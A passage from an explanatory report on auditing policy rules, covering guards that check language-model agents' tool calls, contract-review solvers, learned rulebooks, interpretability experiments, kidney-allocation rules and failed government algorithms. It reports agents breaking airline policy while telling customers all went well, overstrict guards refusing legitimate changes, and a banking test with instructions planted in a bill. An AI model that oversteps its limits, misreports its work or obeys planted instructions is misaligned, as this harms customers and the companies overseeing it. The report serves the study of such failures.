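    allow  if insured(b) and the insurance covers the reason
    otherwise reject
```

The benchmark's cancellation tool contains none of this. It checks little more than whether the booking exists and then cancels it, so an agent that misapplies the policy gets no error message and may tell the customer that all went well. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examined the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, on the airline tasks. In 78% of these failures, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

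Suppose a customer says she booked ten hours ago, but the database shows that she booked three days ago in economy without insurance. If the model relies on her claim and calls `cancel_reservation`, the gate reads the booking time from the database, finds no ground for cancelling, and rejects the call with a reason that the agent can give her. In a benchmark task of this kind, agents with the gate succeeded in 16 of 16 trials, while agents without it succeeded in at most one of 16.

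The insurance condition is harder to check because the database records whether the customer has insurance, but the reason for cancelling comes up only in conversation. Reddy and colleagues gave their gates the proposed call and the database, but not the conversation.

### Four gates written by hand

Reddy and colleagues wrote gates for four airline rules: the cancellation rule, a baggage rule, a ban on changing the number of passengers, and a requirement to read a record before changing it. GPT-4o-mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the gates, and a repetition with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%. The success rate of GPT-5.2, a stronger model, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

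The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. On the other 24, the change was small enough that it could be due to chance. A block did not always lead to success. In one task, the agent kept retrying the forbidden action in all five trials and never found another way.

To count wrongly blocked actions, the researchers compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They included a fifth gate that they had considered but left out of the main test:

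| Gate | Calls blocked | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of the blocks were wrong, and most of those errors came from the baggage gate. Each gate is a short Python function, and the people who wrote the baggage gate could consult the policy as they worked. They found the fault when they compared the gate's decisions with known answers.

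If a gate crashes, the system lets the call through, which someone reading only the rules could miss. This prevents a software fault from blocking customers, but it means the guarantee depends on the gate running properly.

The retail tasks are a useful comparison because their tools already refuse most forbidden changes, which left little for the gates to block. With gates, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a bug blocked calls that the agent had already corrected. The airline result is also limited, because the researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to develop them and did not try stating the same four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions. Stronger wording might have prevented some accidental violations without gates, though it wouldn't help an agent that relies on a false booking date.

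### Letting a language model write the gates

Writing gates by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to extract them from the policy. Many of the extracted rules were unusable. The model turned a clause about authenticating the customer before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status.

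NOMOS looks for such defects with ordinary code. It checks, for example, whether a rule blocks a tool that the rule depends on, or refers to information that the tool doesn't receive. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer. The final gates included only 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 retail candidates. A larger model made fewer of these errors but still made some.

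The gate greatly reduced policy violations. Without it, an agent with 26 billion parameters made 353 calls that changed the airline's database, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke a clause of the policy. With the gate, 3 of 116 such calls did (2.6%). The number of compliant calls fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. In retail, the share of calls that violated the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the figure is 36.8%. Yu and colleagues also counted violations using their reference encoding of the policy, so the count leaves out breaches of any clause they didn't encode. The tax benchmarks had the same weakness.

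The agent also became more consistent. Its success rate on airline tasks improved significantly when it had to complete the same task in all of two, three or four trials, but not when it had only one trial.

To find wrongly blocked actions, the researchers replayed the gates over runs in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. On a development policy, this exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of the relevant calls. On the airline and retail policies, no rule reached the method's 90% alarm threshold, though one refused five of six calls. Such a refusal can be correct, because an agent may reach the right result without asking for a confirmation that the policy requires. But that threshold would miss most of the faults that a customer would complain about.

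In a banking test, attackers planted instructions in text that the agent would read, such as a bill. The gate allowed payments only to people the user had named or already paid. It refused every payment to an attacker's account, but it also wrongly refused to pay a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

### A proof about the checker

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that their guard allows only calls that satisfy the encoded policy. The proof doesn't cover whether the company's text was translated correctly into Lean. A language model drafted that translation and people corrected it.

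LeanGuard's 45 rules encode only the parts of the airline, retail and telecom policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted all 278 tasks with and without the guard. At least 33 forbidden calls changed the database in the runs without the guard, affecting 2% of those runs, and none did in the runs with it. Sankar and colleagues point out that the absence of forbidden changes follows from the design, since the guard and the count use the same rules.

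A language model also judged each run against the original policy. It found violations in 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with a guard that explained its refusals. Some of the remaining flagged violations were the judge's mistakes. For example, it objected to 18 roaming activations because it didn't have the record showing that the customer was abroad. Others reflect what the encoding left out. Across all guarded runs, the judge flagged 182 calls, 69 of which concerned subjects on which LeanGuard had no rule. Of those 69, 23 were about the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests, which the company's policy doesn't regulate either. At most 46 could therefore be coverage gaps, such as transferring a customer to a person too early.

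Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The second drop could be due to chance. Retail did worst, losing 7.9 points even with hints, while the other two domains improved slightly.

LeanGuard also blocked actions that the company would have allowed. Two of its rules are stricter than the source policy, including one on how often an agent may modify a retail order. Those two rules blocked 164 calls, and a fault in how LeanGuard handles prices blocked another 72. Together they account for about one in seven of the 1,702 calls it blocked. The rule on retail orders may explain part of the loss in retail, but the researchers did not test the system without that rule.

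Because the rules are exact, a program can respond to a refusal by searching for a similar action and proving that the rules allow it. Sankar and colleagues tried this retrospectively on 252 refusals that a different value in the call might have avoided. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, most often sending a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so it is unknown how many failed tasks would have succeeded with them.

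### How much of a policy a check can reach

A perfect compliance figure covers only the encoded rules, so its value depends on how much of the policy they represent. Kang and colleagues split the airline's 167-line policy into 43 requirements and labelled what a check would have to read to verify each one. Their labels give this breakdown:

| What the check has to read | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The proposed call alone | 14 |
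| A database lookup, without the conversation | 10 |
| The conversation, sometimes with a lookup | 19 |

They combine the last two rows and conclude that a check that reads only the call cannot cover about two-thirds of the policy. This understates what compiled rules can do, because the gates in all three systems above can also use the database or earlier lookups. Such gates could in principle cover 24 of the 43 requirements. The other 19 include asking whether the customer wants insurance, finding out why they want to cancel, and not offering compensation unless they ask for it.

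Some of the labels are debatable. The ban on compensation "for any other reason" is labeled as checkable from the call alone, although the reason would normally come from the customer. Counting requirements also gives each one equal weight. In the experiment with hand-written gates, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, so one well-chosen rule can matter more than several others.

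A program can enforce a duty about what is said in a conversation if something first records the relevant part as a fact the program can check. LeanGuard does this for confirmations. It is designed to have the customer approve an exact change on a trusted screen, and the approval covers only that change. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the screen and recorded some approvals incorrectly. One omitted a limit the customer had set on the payment.

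### A second model that reads the conversation

Kang and colleagues give the whole decision to a learned model instead. Their system, PolicyGuard, shares its name with an unrelated system for reviewing contracts, so "dialogue verifier" describes it more clearly. Whenever the agent tries to change the database, a second language model checks the conversation against the policy and a checklist for the tool the agent is calling. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the change or blocks it and sends the agent feedback on what is missing, such as an offer of insurance.

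The researchers compared it with ToolGuard, an earlier system that compiles the policy into Python checks. The table gives the percentage of the 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four trials:

| Agent | No guard | Compiled checks | Dialogue verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

The dialogue verifier raised the three agents' scores by 12, 6 and 12 points, nearly all from better refusals. With it, all three agents succeeded in every trial of the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. On the 26 tasks that called for action, their combined total rose only from 24 to 26. With the compiled checks, that total dropped to 13 because the checks blocked so many legitimate changes.

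This is evidence against ToolGuard's checks more than against compiled checks in general, because the hand-written gates for the same airline improved results. The verifier's gains were smaller outside the airline. In retail and in telecom, GPT-5.4 completed one more task out of 114 with the verifier than without it.

To test whether the conversation mattered, the researchers hid it from a version of the verifier that had no checklist. The agent then failed all 104 attempts at tasks that called for action, whereas it succeeded in 26% of them when the verifier had the conversation. This would be expected, since the policy requires a "yes" from the customer and the verifier cannot check for one without the conversation.

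At least for GPT-5.4, a separate verifier helped more than telling the agent to check its own action with the same policy and checklist, which gained 4 points instead of 12.

One objection is that the company has replaced one learned judgement with another, and the second model, the verifier, does make mistakes of its own. It accepted an agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and only the payment tool's own check stopped the purchase. It was also more rigid than the policy, rejecting a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the answer wasn't the single word "yes". An agent completed this task in all four trials without the verifier but in only one with it.

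Another objection is that the verifier is slow. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt it, simulations took 74% longer on average, whereas their compiled gate decides in microseconds. With a cheaper verifier, GPT-5.4 gained only 6 points instead of 12.

A language model had written the checklist, and Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy by hand. It stated 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and 8 partially. It omitted one, the rule that a customer can't change cabin class after flying part of the trip. Of the checklist's 48 items, 5 required something that the policy does not. The checklist also listed a free allowance of three bags instead of four for some gold members.

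All of these errors except the omission would make the verifier block too much. LeanGuard's two stricter rules err in the same direction, as did the law students who encoded "undue hardship". An auditor of encoded policies should probably look for wrongful refusals first, because customers who don't know the policy may never complain about them.

Writing a policy out in more detail can also help a learned model. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that check programming agents' actions against rules such as "permanently deletes data". (Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes a product of this kind.) With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of rule violations and interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions. When each rule also had examples and counterexamples, it caught 98.2% and interrupted 12. Other language models had labelled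 the test cases, so the figures measure agreement with those models. Still, some of the apparent advantage of explicit rules may come from thinking the policy through, whether rules or a learned model then apply it.

### Contract review with a solver

The other system named PolicyGuard separates these two effects more clearly. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) developed it at Fujitsu to check nondisclosure agreements against a company's internal playbook of acceptable terms. A language model answers small questions about the text, and a solver applies the rules to the answers.

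One rule detects definitions of confidential information that are too broad. Write W for "covers written information", M for "requires a confidentiality marking", O for "covers oral information", C for "requires written confirmation of what was said" and V for "waives marking altogether". The rule flags the contract when

(W ∧ ¬M) ∨ (O ∧ ¬C) ∨ V

is true. If a contract protects everything said in meetings and never asks for a written summary, O is true, C is false and the solver raises a flag. The reviewer can read the five answers, each with the passage that supports it, and work through the formula by hand.

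The test applied 95 guidelines to each of five real contracts, for a total of 475 decisions. The company's legal team had produced or verified the correct answers. The contract reviewer, using GPT-4.1, got 93.4% of the decisions right. When the same model was given the guideline and the contract and answered directly, it got 75.8% right, which is lower than the 86.5% it would have scored by marking everything compliant.

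Because violations were rare, a better measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of violations found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The contract reviewer averaged 73.7%, compared with 42.2% for direct answers. Most of the difference came from direct answers raising more false alarms. On the contract with the most violations, the contract reviewer found 87% of them and direct answers found 81%, but 84% of the contract reviewer's flags were correct, compared with 50% for direct answers. The contract reviewer did less well on a contract with only five violations, where about half of its flags were wrong.

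To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 clearer versions of the guidelines but no solver. In the table, "rewritten rule" means the precise plain-language condition from which the system derives its formula. A decision counts in the last column only if all ten repeated runs were correct.

| What decides | Correct in one run (%) | Correct in all ten runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
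| Model with original guideline | 76.1 | 69.1 |
| Model with summary | 81.4 | 76.1 |
| Model with rewritten rule | 82.0 | 77.2 |
| Model with guideline and rewritten rule | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| Model answers questions, solver decides | 93.4 | 92.1 |

Better wording accounts for 8.3 of the 17.3 points gained, and the small questions and solver together account for the other 9. The experiment can't separate the effects of the questions and the solver, because no version had the model answer the questions and then combine the answers itself. A good model could probably do that for a formula with five conditions.

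Decisions became more consistent mainly with the full system. 97% of its decisions stayed the same across ten runs, so an auditor who reran a review would usually get the same result. The remaining variation had to come from the model's answers to the small questions.

The company's lawyers could also correct faults one at a time. One question asked whether information had to carry a marking "at the time of disclosure", a condition that nobody had intended, so the reviewer changed only the question. In another rule, the answers were correct but the formula combined them badly, so the reviewer changed the formula. A third rule worked as intended, but the lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that contract and left the rule unchanged. If the model had given a direct answer instead, the reviewer would have known only that the lawyers disagreed with it.

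The automatic tests could detect only rules that missed violations. For each rule, the developers wrote a clause that broke it and checked that the system raised a flag. A rule that flagged every contract would therefore pass these tests.

Stronger models may also need the solver less. On a subset of 40 guidelines and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.0% using the original playbook, close to the 87.1% the contract reviewer scored with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The contract reviewer scored well above both results with GPT-4.1.

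### A rulebook learned from mistakes

All of these systems try to restate an existing policy. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) presents LEDGER, which adds rules learned from data. A language model first applies the written policy to several hundred cases with known answers. A stronger model then uses the mistakes to write about ten additional rules in plain English. Each rule states when it does not apply, and exceptions come before prohibitions. The official policy stays unchanged, and for each new case the first model reports which rules it used.

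The extra rules raised accuracy from 75.1% to 85.7% on a test of unfair terms in consumer contracts, correcting 46 decisions and introducing 9 new errors. They raised accuracy from 60.2% to 68.6% on a test of hate speech, correcting 79 decisions and introducing 37 new errors.

LEDGER also keeps an audit record for each rule, based on the training cases for which the model cited it. One hate speech rule, which classifies certain posts as normal, has 47 such cases. It corrected 19 mistakes, left 23 correct decisions unchanged, made 3 correct decisions wrong and failed to correct 2 mistakes. LEDGER locks a rule this reliable against further automatic changes, but only one of the ten rules in that playbook qualified. Another rule was right in only 30 of 63 cases. LEDGER kept it because it corrected 16 decisions and made only 8 wrong, but marked it for repair.

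A reviewer could hardly tell those two rules apart by reading them, but the record shows a clear difference. The record probably makes the rules look better than they are, because it comes from the cases that shaped them. People can keep such a record for rules they wrote themselves, as the count of wrongly blocked calls for each airline gate shows.

The learned rules also affected fairness. On the hate speech test, they reduced the number of harmless posts about certain groups that the model labeled hateful from 56 to 23 out of 137. On a third test, of implied social bias, the number of such errors rose from 2 to 5 out of 27. Those numbers are small, but no one could have detected the increase without outcome data.

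LEDGER makes it harder to sort systems into explicit and learned, because who writes a rule and what applies it are separate matters:

| System | Source of the rules | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written airline gates | People, from the policy | Program |
| NOMOS | Language model, from the policy | Program |
| LeanGuard | Language model and people, from the policy | Program |
| Dialogue verifier | Policy text, plus a model-written checklist | Language model |
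| Contract reviewer | Language model and people, from the playbook | Solver, on a model's answers |
| LEDGER | Policy text, plus rules learned from labelled cases | Language model |

Anyone can compare LEDGER's rules with the policy, as with R1 to R3 at the shop. But no program executes those rules as written, so they aren't explicit constraints. The model cites rules to explain its decisions, and Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge that a citation doesn't prove the rule caused the decision. They found, however, that editing or removing a rule usually changed the decisions that cited it. An auditor would still have to test the citations, like any other reasons a model gives.

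## Experiments on whether people find errors in models they can read

Rudin assumes, in arguing for readable models, that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. The programmers of the bankruptcy tools could read every line of their own code and mostly didn't notice the misreadings in it, but they weren't looking for any. In a fairer test, researchers give many people the same model, show only some of them how it works, and then present a case that the model gets badly wrong.

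### Pricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people who do small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They posted the results in February 2018 and published a later version in 2021.

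Each participant estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model. The small version of the model used two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The large version kept these weights and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants had the small version and others the large one, and half of each group could see the weights while the rest saw only the predictions. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments for which both versions gave the same figure, so with one exception everybody received the same advice. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

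In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then they went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of the twelve were ordinary. The last was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the small version prices at

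3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. It adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment doesn't need, and anyone who can see the weights can calculate this.

People who saw the small version's weights were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. Based on the test statistics, this advantage accounts for about 13% of the variation between participants. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the large version with hidden weights, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

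On the three-bathroom apartment, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model. Their estimates were about $37,000 closer to its inflated $1.5 million, judging by the same statistics. That is a small difference, about 1% of the variation between participants, but it goes in the opposite direction from what the case for readable models predicts. It also came back in two of the other three experiments:

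| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the three-bathroom price | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse | 0.9% |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse | 2.9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference | – |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Worse | 3.3% |
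| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | No significant difference | – |

The researchers did not predict whether seeing the model's weights would make people better or worse at correcting it in the first experiment. Before the second, which lowered prices to typical US levels, they predicted that it would make people worse, and the result confirmed this.

The other unusual apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the small version predicted $1,190,000. In the first two experiments, people without a model estimated its price most accurately. People with a model made better estimates than the model did, but its prediction still raised their estimates, whether or not they could see the weights.

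### Why the workings got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload is the cause, with people too busy studying the weights to notice an apartment's strange layout. The first hint came from the third experiment, in which participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model. They had therefore already looked closely at each apartment, and the harm from seeing the weights disappeared.

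Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guesses of the model's prediction while making their final estimates. Those who knew the weights had guessed the prediction accurately, so their guesses for the three-bathroom apartment were too high, like the model's prediction. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the harm remained, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation.

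In the same experiment, half of the participants saw a red message on the odd apartments asking them to take into account the "unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." Participants who saw the message corrected the model more, and among them, those who could see the weights did about as well as those who couldn't.

This supports an explanation based on attention, but "overload" seems a strong word for a formula with three numbers. People may also find a prediction more convincing when they can follow the arithmetic behind it, as the researchers suggested before the first experiment. The red message would probably have helped under either explanation. The results for the large version with visible weights fit the idea of overload better. In the first two experiments, people shown this version were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates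 on ordinary apartments, although the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards.

The explanations support the same precautions. Reviewers could decide a case themselves before they see the system's answer, and software could flag unusual cases for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend both, and also suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, but they had not tested these as designs for working systems. With the first precaution, a reviewer at the refund shop would read the email about the flooded house and decide from the policy before opening the derivation. Someone who starts with "41 days, no rule for hardship, R3, refuse" may find each step correct and never think about the flood.

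### People who are looking for errors

A paid auditor differs from these participants in several ways. The participants received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for catching the model's mistake. Their task was to estimate prices, not to say what was wrong with the formula. They also had no policy to compare it with, whereas an auditor of R1 to R3 has the shop's own sentence about refunds and is looking for a mismatch.

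The researchers' own task was more like an auditor's. They needed apartments that the model would misprice, and when they read its weights they saw at once that it overvalued additional bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula that distracted lay people therefore helped experts who were looking for a fault. This is only an anecdote about one team and its own model, but it suggests that what readers are trying to do matters as much as whether they can see the formula.

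To measure how well auditors find errors, researchers have to plant some, called seeded faults. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked a language-model system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 29% of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. On average, they agreed less with the wrong ratings than with the correct ones, but this rarely led them to change their own ratings.

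The experiment shows that professionals who check an automated system can miss nearly half of even its largest errors. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore measure its own reviewers' detection rate and check whether they act on what they find. The experiment can't show whether rules would have helped, because these experts judged a system's outputs and had no rules to read.

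*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) comes closer to testing readable explanations. Its method uses a language model to write corrections to predictions from tables of data. Two non-experts rated these corrections 4.1 out of 5 for readability and 3.6 for plausibility. They could also recognise a failure that the researchers had induced by shuffling the data's labels. But the ratings don't show that the corrections were right, since a rule that wrongly used `< 30` instead of `<= 30` would presumably score well too. The paper calls for expert review before anyone uses the method in a new field.

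### Rules that are readable only one at a time

The small apartment formula fits on one line. Most working models are longer, and a set of rules can be hard to follow even if each rule is simple. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, gives an example from a standard dataset of 200 crabs, which a program has to sort into two classes. A method called RuleFit learned a set of rules from the data, each with a weight. To classify a crab, the program adds up the weights of all the rules that the crab satisfies. These are two of them:

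| Rule | Index | Frontal lobe | Body depth | Weight | Training crabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ≤ 23.5 | ≤ 17.3 | ≤ 11.45 | −1.23 | 38 |
| B | ≤ 26.0 | ≤ 17.75 | ≤ 11.3 | +0.17 | 38 |

The index is a number that the dataset gives each crab, and the other two columns are body measurements. The rules use the same three variables with slightly different limits, but their weights have opposite signs. Of the 38 crabs that satisfy rule B, 36 also satisfy rule A, and for those 36 the two rules together contribute −1.06. Someone who reads only rule B would miss this and conclude that small crabs with a low index are slightly more likely to be in the positive class.

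The same model also contains nested thresholds. One rule subtracts 0.87 if the index is at most 23.5 and the frontal lobe at most 17.1. Another subtracts 0.11 if they are at most 24.5 and 18.05. Any crab that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A crab with an index of 20, a frontal lobe of 16 and a body depth of 11 meets all four rules, which contribute

−1.23 + 0.17 − 0.87 − 0.11 = −2.04.

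A reviewer would still have to find every other rule that applies to this crab. In this model, as many as 35 rules applied to a single crab.

Written policies seldom add up weights, but their rules overlap too, as T2 and T3 did in the shop's refund table. If a program stops at the first matching rule, only one rule decides each case, but then each rule's meaning depends on all the rules above it. For example, nobody can tell what the shop's "otherwise refuse" covers without reading R1 and R2.

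Krishnamoorthy tries to measure the reading load by counting the conditions that a reviewer must read. These are averages over 12 datasets, most of them medical:

| Type of model | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per decision | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy's method | 72 | 30 | 0.830 |
| RuleFit | 78 | 78 | 0.831 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 13,597 | 29 | 0.853 |
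| XGBoost | 1,773 | 279 | 0.838 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. XGBoost combines hundreds of small decision trees and is usually considered opaque. The explainable boosting machine is a popular readable model that adds up a separate effect for each variable and for some pairs of variables. A reviewer has to read only about 29 conditions to see why the model rejected one patient, but an average of more than 13,000 to approve the whole model. A few datasets with many variables inflate that average, and the median is 514.

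Krishnamoorthy's method allows each variable in at most one tree, and each case follows a single path through each tree, so conflicts like the one between rules A and B can't arise between trees. RuleFit has almost as few conditions, so the count misses what makes its rules confusing. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the counts measure workload, not mental effort, and that only studies with experts could show whether fewer conditions make reviews faster or better.

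Even a short rule can mislead a reviewer about why a model decided as it did. In a breast cancer dataset, one of Krishnamoorthy's rules used the perimeter of the cell nuclei, the concavity of their outline and a measure called radius error. When a variable that the rule didn't use was removed, the method produced a rule with area error in place of radius error. The two rules picked out the same patients and had nearly the same weight. A doctor couldn't tell from either rule alone that an equally good alternative existed. They might reasonably conclude from the first rule that radius error was important, but might never consider it if they read only the second.

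### Reviewing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

When a manageable set of rules covers most decisions, reviewers can check the rules once instead of checking every decision. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for kidney transplants in the United States, where nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient. Organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in the order of the waiting list, but the kidney deteriorates while they search for a recipient. So they sometimes skip patients to place a kidney quickly, which is unfair to those patients.

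The researchers trained models on past offers to predict whether a patient would accept a given kidney within the first 100 offers. If p is that probability, keeping to the list has an expected cost of 1 − p, the risk of wasting the kidney. Skipping the list has an expected cost of βp, where β is the cost of passing over patients unnecessarily. The list is the better choice when

1 − p ≤ βp, that is, when p ≥ 1/(1 + β).

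Setting β to 0.5 makes the threshold two-thirds. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p, and the system applies the rule only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. Two readable models, both fitted to data, then must not contradict each other. On 21,574 test kidneys, this procedure used 113 rules to decide 93.5% of cases and left 6.5% for individual review.

One of them, C51, covers kidneys from donors who have a good overall quality score but a high level of creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, and whose records don't give lack of oxygen as the cause of death. Between 15.8% and 53.4% of such kidneys are accepted within 100 offers, so the rule recommends skipping the list. It applied to 222 test kidneys. A doctor who objects to C51 can challenge all 222 decisions at once, which would be very hard with an opaque model. Reading the rules also raises questions that nobody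 would otherwise ask, such as why one of them depends on whether the donor's state was California.

No doctor has yet reviewed the rules in this way. For the trial audit, Pollack and colleagues used an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6. The agent chose 18 research papers and two other documents, developed its own criteria, and compared the rules with them. It recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and reversing eight. If all its advice were sound, 81% of the test kidneys would remain eligible for automation.

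Some of that advice gives good reason for doubt. The researchers planted no errors among the rules, so nobody knows how many bad ones the agent approved. The agent's instructions encouraged it to be permissive. It wrote individual reasons for the eight reversals and a few referrals, but decided on the other rules by group, for example generally approving those that kept to the waiting list. For two of the reversals, it cited research on lower-quality kidneys that, as the paper notes, can't settle the question for the kidneys these rules cover.

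The other six reversals, including C51's, rest on evidence that transplants from donors with this kind of injury can last as long as others. But the rule predicts whether anyone will *accept* the kidney. If surgeons keep refusing such kidneys, returning them to the list could waste more of them, however good the medical evidence is. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that the case for reversing one of these rules also depends on how doctors behave.

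Language models vary widely in their ability to find planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of subtle errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even blatant ones. GPT-6 is a strong model, but a hospital should still test it with planted errors before trusting its approval of a rule.

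Reviewing the rules is also harder than the comparison between 113 rules and 21,574 kidneys suggests. Many of the rules overlap. One typical group of good kidneys satisfies five of them at once, so a reviewer has to understand how the system combines them. The printed summaries also leave out conditions. C51 applies even when the donor's quality score is missing, but its summary doesn't mention this, so a physician who approved the summary would have approved something slightly different from what the program executes. Still, a team of doctors could read all 113 rules in full in a few days.

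### Similar rules and different behaviour

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) shows that approving a system because its rules look the same as those of an already approved system can fail badly when the rules are descriptions of a learned model. Liu trained eight agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right.

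To describe what each agent had learned, Liu divided each of the four measurements of the cart and pole into four ranges, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible conditions. A condition and a push became a rule if the agent had been in that condition at least eight times and had chosen that push at least 70% of those times.

Two of the agents had 77 conditions in common, and their rules gave the same push in all 77. But in 10,000 new situations, the agents chose the same push only 51.38% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. One agent kept the pole up for the full 500 steps, while the other kept it up for about 131 on average.

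Liu attributes the perfect match between the rules largely to the coarse ranges. The 70% requirement also allows agents with the same rule to act differently. If a condition covers ten equally common situations and each agent pushes left in seven of them, both get the rule "push left". But they may each go right in a different three, and then they agree in only four of the ten. The rules also describe what the agents did during training, when they still chose partly at random. In the test, each always took its preferred action.

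When Liu set a stricter requirement, accepting only rules with at least 90% consistency, the combined rules of several agents covered none of the decisions in the test, and a backup agent had to make them all.

R1 to R3 avoid this problem because the program executes them directly. Two shops that run the same three lines on the same facts will give the same answers. But similar encodings can still disagree, as Graus found with the Dutch permit rules, so a reviewer should compare two systems by running them on the same cases.

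Liu therefore treats auditability as several separate properties, each needing its own test. The agents' logs passed every integrity check, and when Liu changed a single reward in a copy of one log, the checking program rejected the copy at the first step. An auditor could be sure that the logs recorded what the agents had done and still be wrong about what the agents would do next.

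## What happened when governments used coded rules and learned scores

Inquiries, audits, lawsuits and journalists' investigations can show what happens once a faulty system starts deciding real cases, which experiments can't. They have documented five government systems well enough for comparison. The first three applied coded rules, and the last two used learned models.

| System | What it did | What was wrong | Who exposed it | What followed |
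|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Calculated welfare debts | Treated yearly income as if people earned it evenly | Recipients, a welfare organisation, tribunal members, two court cases | Refunds, a royal commission, settlements up to 2026 |
| MiDAS, Michigan, fraud cases from 2013–2015 | Decided whether benefit claimants had committed fraud | Many false accusations | Claimants, a TV station, state reviewers | Case reviews and refunds |
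| Home-care algorithm, Arkansas, from 2016 | Set hours of care | Inadequate notice, and allegedly improper cuts | Legal aid lawyers and their clients | Court orders, settlement in 2023 |
| Rotterdam, 2017–2021 | Scored welfare recipients for fraud risk | Discrimination and inaccuracy | Outside auditors, then journalists | The city paused it |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam, pilot | Flagged welfare applications for investigation | Bias, and no gain over staff | The city's own tests | The city dropped it |

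### How averaging created a debt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used a program to look for overpayments. The program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person didn't explain the difference, the department demanded repayment. The Federal Court of Australia gives this account in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation.

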